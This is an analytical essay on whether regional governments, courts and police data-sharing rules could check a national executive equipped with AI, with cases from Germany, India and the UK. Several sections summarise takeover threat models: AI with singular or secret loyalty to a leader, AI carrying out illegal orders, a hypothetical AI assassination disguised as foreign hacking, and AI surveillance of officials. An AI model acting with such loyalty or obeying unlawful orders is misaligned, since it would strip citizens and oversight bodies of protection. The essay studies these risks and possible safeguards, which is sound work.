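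### Why forces share data, and what they give up

Each country has built shared systems partly because separate ones had failed. In 2002 a school caretaker, Ian Huntley, murdered two girls in Soham, in eastern England. Police elsewhere had known of several earlier allegations against him, but his pre-employment check missed them. An inquiry then called for the national database. India proposed NATGRID after gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. In Germany, a neo-Nazi group murdered ten people in several Länder between 2000 and 2007 while the authorities failed to combine what they knew. Investigators also wrongly suspected the victims' families, an error that better software would not have prevented.

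Sharing can save money too, since sixteen Länder or 43 English and Welsh forces need not each build the same tool. It can also make safeguards easier to apply. A single test of the British software revealed a bias that affected all its users, and a small force could hardly have run that test itself. According to Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, most of these tools count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which will place extra duties on them.

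One argument against sharing police data is that inconvenience protects people. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, argue that the software removes bureaucratic friction that serves as a check under the rule of law. Investigators who can search another Land's data themselves no longer have to telephone its police and explain the request to someone who might refuse it.

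Misuse is also harder to notice. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, warns that parliaments know too little about the software to hold governments responsible for it. A Land parliament will find this even harder when a federal agency does the searching. For the BKA's analysis, the bill requires training, protection against unauthorised access and a log that names the person targeted, so GFF (2026), a German civil rights group, slightly overstates the problem when it says that the federal plans contain nothing to protect sensitive police data from abuse or manipulation. But the federal data protection commissioner also thinks that the plans conflict with higher-ranking law, according to a Bundestag paper of July 2026.

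Much of the benefit comes from narrow searches for a name, a fingerprint or a car. A region could allow those automatically but require its approval for any wider analysis of its records, except in emergencies. Police would answer that they need the wider analysis to find suspects whose names they do not yet know, and the Constitutional Court accepted that it can help find them. A log that the region's own data protection authority could read would be a safeguard that did not delay any search. The German bill requires the BKA to keep a log, but the bill has no expiry date and no provision for evaluation, so the federal government would not have to return to the Länder later and justify how it had used their data.

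## Whether regional governments would slow an executive equipped with AI

Shared police data lets a central executive use its own staff for some work that once required a region's officers. Advanced AI could let it do that work without most of those staff. Landau and colleagues expect American states to slow a would-be autocrat because duplicating the states' workforce would be enormously expensive. In 2008, about 1.1 million police worked for US state and local governments, and only 120,000 for the federal government. State prosecutors' offices had nearly seven times as many staff as federal ones. A president with good enough AI would have to hire far fewer people to make up the difference.

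### Why AI might strengthen the centre

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed version of this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and people sometimes refuse illegal or immoral orders. AI could remove this limit if it replaced those people and had singular loyalty, meaning it obeyed one leader instead of the law or an institution.

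AI probably won't be loyal to a leader by default, because many people will press for systems that follow the law. But leaders have authority over the institutions that buy AI, and they can use that authority to demand obedience. The rules an AI is trained to follow can also conflict. In one scenario, an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. Developers might also build in a secret loyalty to someone else, or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves.

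AI could help a leader weaken a democracy without force. Governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use these powers fully, perhaps only against opponents, and could search the constitution for loopholes. Replacing an electoral commission's staff with loyal AI would remove people whose job is to check the executive. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that gradual changes, such as growing inequality and a public less able to understand events, could be as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power.

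O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, describe four ways in which AI could weaken the checks on a US president:

- Officials may refuse an unlawful order because of their conscience or because a later government could prosecute them. AI has neither reason unless the law requires developers to supply one.
- Agencies will build their AI to keep secrets, so it won't leak. Employees exposed many past scandals, including the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.
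- AI systems could finish a coordinated action before any court can stop it, which leaves the victims to seek compensation afterwards.
- It may be hard to prove that a government's AI carried out an online attack. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, imagine a president's AI agents killing an election opponent by hacking a campaign bus, while copying the coding style of foreign hackers.

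AI has been called a centralising technology because a government can control data centres and trained models more easily than the skills of millions of people.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that a president could gain much of this control with existing tools. Software could read officials' emails for signs of disloyalty, and a model trained on the president's speeches could check every draft decision against the president's likely wishes. In 2025 the Trump administration used a language model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. A leader could therefore use AI to control officials well before AI could replace them.

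| Work | AI it assumes | Use in government it assumes | Regional governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Better than top human experts at strategy, public administration and weapons design, and able to run robots | Wide use in government and the armed forces for singular loyalty. A few people with sole access to the best AI would be dangerous even without this. | Not discussed in the main text |
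| O'Keefe and colleagues | Existing systems for many of the risks. For the largest, agents that match human experts at any computer task. | AI agents doing much of the work of federal staff | One question, about states that misuse AI |
| Rozenshtein | Existing tools, or tools a few years away | Monitoring and decision systems across federal agencies | Mentioned as users of facial recognition, not as a check |

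All three works focus on checks inside the national government, such as legislatures, courts and civil servants, so applying their arguments to an Indian state, a German Land or the Scottish Government is an inference.

### How far governments have got by late 2026

AI has advanced faster than governments have adopted it. Rozenshtein predicted in 2025 that AI would produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030, and it was doing so in 2026. But in May 2026 O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the US executive works.

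US federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*. That count is a poor measure of how much work the AI does. In a trial cited in the same article, civil servants with an AI assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day, about 5% of an eight-hour day. Senior UK officials were still discussing in July 2026 how to get AI in policing and justice beyond "isolated pilots", according to Civil Service World's *Realising the opportunities of AI in justice, policing and security* (2026).

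The Dutch government has a more ambitious plan to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15% of the total, as part of a wider push to use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). The plan exempts the police and the armed forces, whose cooperation a leader would need most in a seizure of power. Experts warn that many government tasks are still hard to automate.

None of this amounts to a workforce that could run a country for one leader, but fairly simple AI can already help a government repress people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems in use in democracies and autocracies. In China's Xinjiang region, police combine advanced cameras with a system that uses simple rules to pick people for detention. The most important factors were merged official data and a lack of effective oversight, and a government can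 have both without the newest models.

### What regional resistance depends on

A German chancellor with AI would still need 46 Bundesrat votes to amend the constitution and 35 to use federal coercion under Article 37. But AI could help the chancellor find ways to avoid a vote. Federal ministers have already put the parts of their police-data plans that needed the Bundesrat's consent into a separate bill, and AI could look for a similar split in every bill the government writes. The law protects regions less in India and the UK, where a few officials can draft the centre's strongest measures, such as a proclamation of President's Rule or a bill to abolish the Scottish Parliament. AI would make more difference afterwards, when the centre had to govern the region.

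The largest change is that AI could make national executives less dependent on regional staff. A Land's officials could still refuse to obey a federal minister, but the minister might need them less. Regions could also weaken themselves by automating. When India's central government takes over a state today, it inherits police and civil servants who may delay its orders or stay loyal to the dismissed ministers. If the state had replaced many of them with AI that follows the orders of whoever holds legal authority, the Governor would have a fully cooperative workforce from the first day. A region that wants to save money on staff still has good reason to automate, and may not consider who could later control the system.

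The centre already has an information advantage where it can search regional records, and AI would let it examine far more of them. Regions would also hear less about the centre's plans, since fewer people would know of them, and this would make bad faith harder to prove in court. In India, *Bommai* lets judges ask for the facts behind the dismissal of a state government, but a central government with AI could assemble a long and plausible file on any state within hours. AI could also help regions challenge the centre, because software can record every instruction exactly. Such records would be better evidence than an official's memory, if the law requires the centre to keep them and hand them over.

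AI does not shorten the periods that a constitution sets. The Bundesrat would still have six weeks to comment on a government bill, and elections would still be held on schedule. But an executive equipped with AI could more easily outpace a lawsuit. Indian judges took almost five years to rule on Bommai's dismissal. Even the 44 days that Uttarakhand waited for a floor test would be too long if the centre could freeze bank accounts or strike names off a voter roll in an afternoon. A court would be useful against such measures only if it acted before they began, as Germany's constitutional court did with Adenauer's television channel.

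Physical force is harder to automate. Forethought assumes robots that can replace soldiers, though not necessarily all of them, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Even without such robots, a government can manage with fewer officers if it uses AI to decide where to send them. People who had joined past protests in Moscow reported that police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had begun. Sania and colleagues attribute this to Sfera, a facial recognition system. Arresting a few organisers at home takes far fewer officers than controlling a crowd. Regional police would still exist, but regional ministers have seldom been willing to use them against the central government, and Prussia's ministers were not willing to do so in 1932.

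A leader's allies have little reason to resist from regional office, with or without AI, but AI might change how many regions they win. If only one party had superhuman help with strategy and persuasion, it could probably win more regional elections, whereas AI that every party can buy should favour none of them so clearly. AI could also discourage opposition-held regions from resisting. Forethought points out that coups often succeed by appearing inevitable. In the earlier example of East and West, East gives way once it thinks West is unlikely to resist, so a flood of convincing false reports that West will not resist could be enough to make East give way.

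Money might also affect party incentives. A government that lives mainly on taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as is true of some oil-rich governments. It could also afford to buy regional governments' consent, much as Chávez used oil income to build programmes that bypassed Venezuela's governors. Regional politicians would still need their own voters, so at least some would have a reason to refuse the money.

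### An illustration: one large Land refuses

Suppose Germany's federal government cancels the residence permits of a large group of people and orders the police to find and remove them, but one large Land refuses to take part. The figures here are illustrative assumptions, except for the national headcounts.

The Länder employ about 250,000 police staff, of whom this Land has a fifth, or 50,000. With the Land's cooperation, the order would take a fifth of their time for a year, or 10,000 staff-years. Without that cooperation, the work would fall to the Federal Police, which has about 55,000 staff and can spare a tenth of them, or 5,500, because the rest have to guard borders, stations and airports. If AI does a share *s* of the tasks, people still have to do 10,000 × (1 − *s*) staff-years of work, which would take the federal officers about 22 × (1 − *s*) months.

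| Share of tasks AI does | Staff-years left for people | Months the federal officers need |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 22 |
| 5% | 9,500 | 21 |
| 25% | 7,500 | 16 |
| 45% | 5,500 | 12 |
| 75% | 2,500 | 5 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 2 |

Without AI, the Land's refusal lengthens a 12-month operation to 22 months. An assistant that saves 5% of everyone's time, as in the civil servants' trial, barely shortens that. If it saves 45%, the federal officers finish in about 12 months, as quickly as the Land's police would have without AI, so the refusal no longer delays the operation.

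Some tasks allow much larger savings. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing video, in which 20 people with AI now do work that once took 2,000. With the same saving on every task, the federal officers would finish in about a week. But to remove people, someone has to knock on doors, make arrests and drive the vans. If 60% of the work needs officers on the spot, the operation takes at least 13 months, even if software does the rest instantly.

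Local obstruction could restore the delay. If neighbours block the streets and each visit takes twice as many officers, the physical work rises from 6,000 to 12,000 staff-years. The operation then takes 26 months even if AI does all the desk work. Residents who obstruct officers would give the Land more time than clerks who refuse to open files, unless the federal government had robots that could replace the officers.

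A region has much less protection against orders that officials can carry out entirely at a desk. Cancelling licences or stopping benefit payments requires no visits, so AI might do nearly all the work. This is why India's central government could bypass the states on citizenship applications but not on a national register.

The same assumptions give very different results in India and the UK. A large Indian state might have a tenth of the country's 2.1 million state police, and a fifth of their time would be 42,000 staff-years. A tenth of the central government's 953,000 armed police could cover this more than twice over, so it wouldn't need AI. In Scotland, a fifth of the police's time is about 3,280 staff-years, but a tenth of the National Crime Agency's officers would supply only 554. AI would have to do about 83% of the work to make up the shortfall, unless ministers could get officers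 from English forces. On headcount alone, AI would change the balance most in Germany and the UK, where the central government has few police of its own.

### Could regions, courts and the law keep up?

Regional governments can buy AI too. A state government with few lawyers could use it to examine every central order the day it arrives and have a lawsuit ready by the next morning. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for giving the US Congress and state attorneys general their own technical experts, so that oversight does not depend on the executive. Forethought wants developers to share their strongest systems with several independent groups, such as auditors and legislators from all the main parties. Regional governments, especially opposition-run ones, would be a natural addition to that list.

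However, a region's AI may not be independent of the centre. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) finds that even high-security federal agencies rely heavily on commercial cloud and AI companies. If a region rents its systems from the same few companies, the centre could press them to cut the region off, and the companies would usually lose more by offending the larger customer. A region can change supplier, as North Rhine-Westphalia did, but this protects it less if both suppliers use the same underlying model or data centres.

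*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes public AI infrastructure so that governments need not depend on companies. If the national government owned it, regions would depend on the national government instead. It would be safer for several regions to run models that anyone can download on their own computers, because no company could then withdraw them. A president could also run such a model without a company's consent, and Rozenshtein notes that the company behind the model used on federal employees' emails could not have refused. A central government could still restrict the chips and electricity that a region needs to run a model at scale. Even with equal AI, a region would lack the centre's legal powers, and under President's Rule in India the centre would take over the state's AI along with the rest of its government.

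Courts and legislatures could use AI to act faster. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether developers could design government AI to comply automatically with court orders and to report abuses to legislators. They also suggest giving judges better AI tools, so the executive does not get too far ahead of the courts. Such tools would help with cases that are slow because they are complicated, such as Kerala's dispute over borrowing. They would help less when judges put off a hard decision, and not at all when judges cannot hear a case, as in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa.

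Another response is to require AI to follow the law. *Law-Following AI* warns that a government could otherwise staff itself with "AI henchmen", which would carry out illegal orders more readily than people do. It proposes requiring AI agents to refuse such orders, as human agents must. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules telling their models to avoid illegal acts, although in 2025 it was unclear how well the models complied. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) questions whether developers can build in legal compliance that lasts.

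Even an AI system that followed the law perfectly would protect a region only as far as the law does. In Germany, it should refuse to help with federal coercion until the Bundesrat consents. In the UK, it would help to close the Scottish Parliament once Westminster had passed an Act closing it. In India, it would run a state for the centre under President's Rule until a court stopped it. Courts can also disagree, as they did over Uttarakhand in 2016, when such a system would have had to change sides twice in two days. Developers could train AI to follow the courts' reading of the law, but Forethought warns that judges could seize power themselves if powerful AI always obeyed them.

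Regional leaders may misuse AI as well. If the AfD-led government in Saxony-Anhalt could replace many of the officials it inherited with AI loyal to the premier, fewer people could object to an unlawful order, and the federal government would find it harder to discover abuses. Giving every region powerful AI as a defence against the centre would therefore increase the danger from regional governments already hostile to democracy.

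Dividing control among many bodies does not always make abuse less likely. Sania and colleagues found that centralised systems face fewer vetoes, but that scattered ones can escape oversight because nobody is clearly responsible. Their example is Flock Safety, a US company whose number-plate cameras serve police forces, businesses and neighbourhood associations. The company cannot detect when a user abuses the system, and regulators have struggled to control it. Local control worked better in Amsterdam, where officials scrapped a system the city had built to check welfare applications. In tests, it had wrongly flagged more applications from people who were not Dutch citizens and had performed worse than the existing process.
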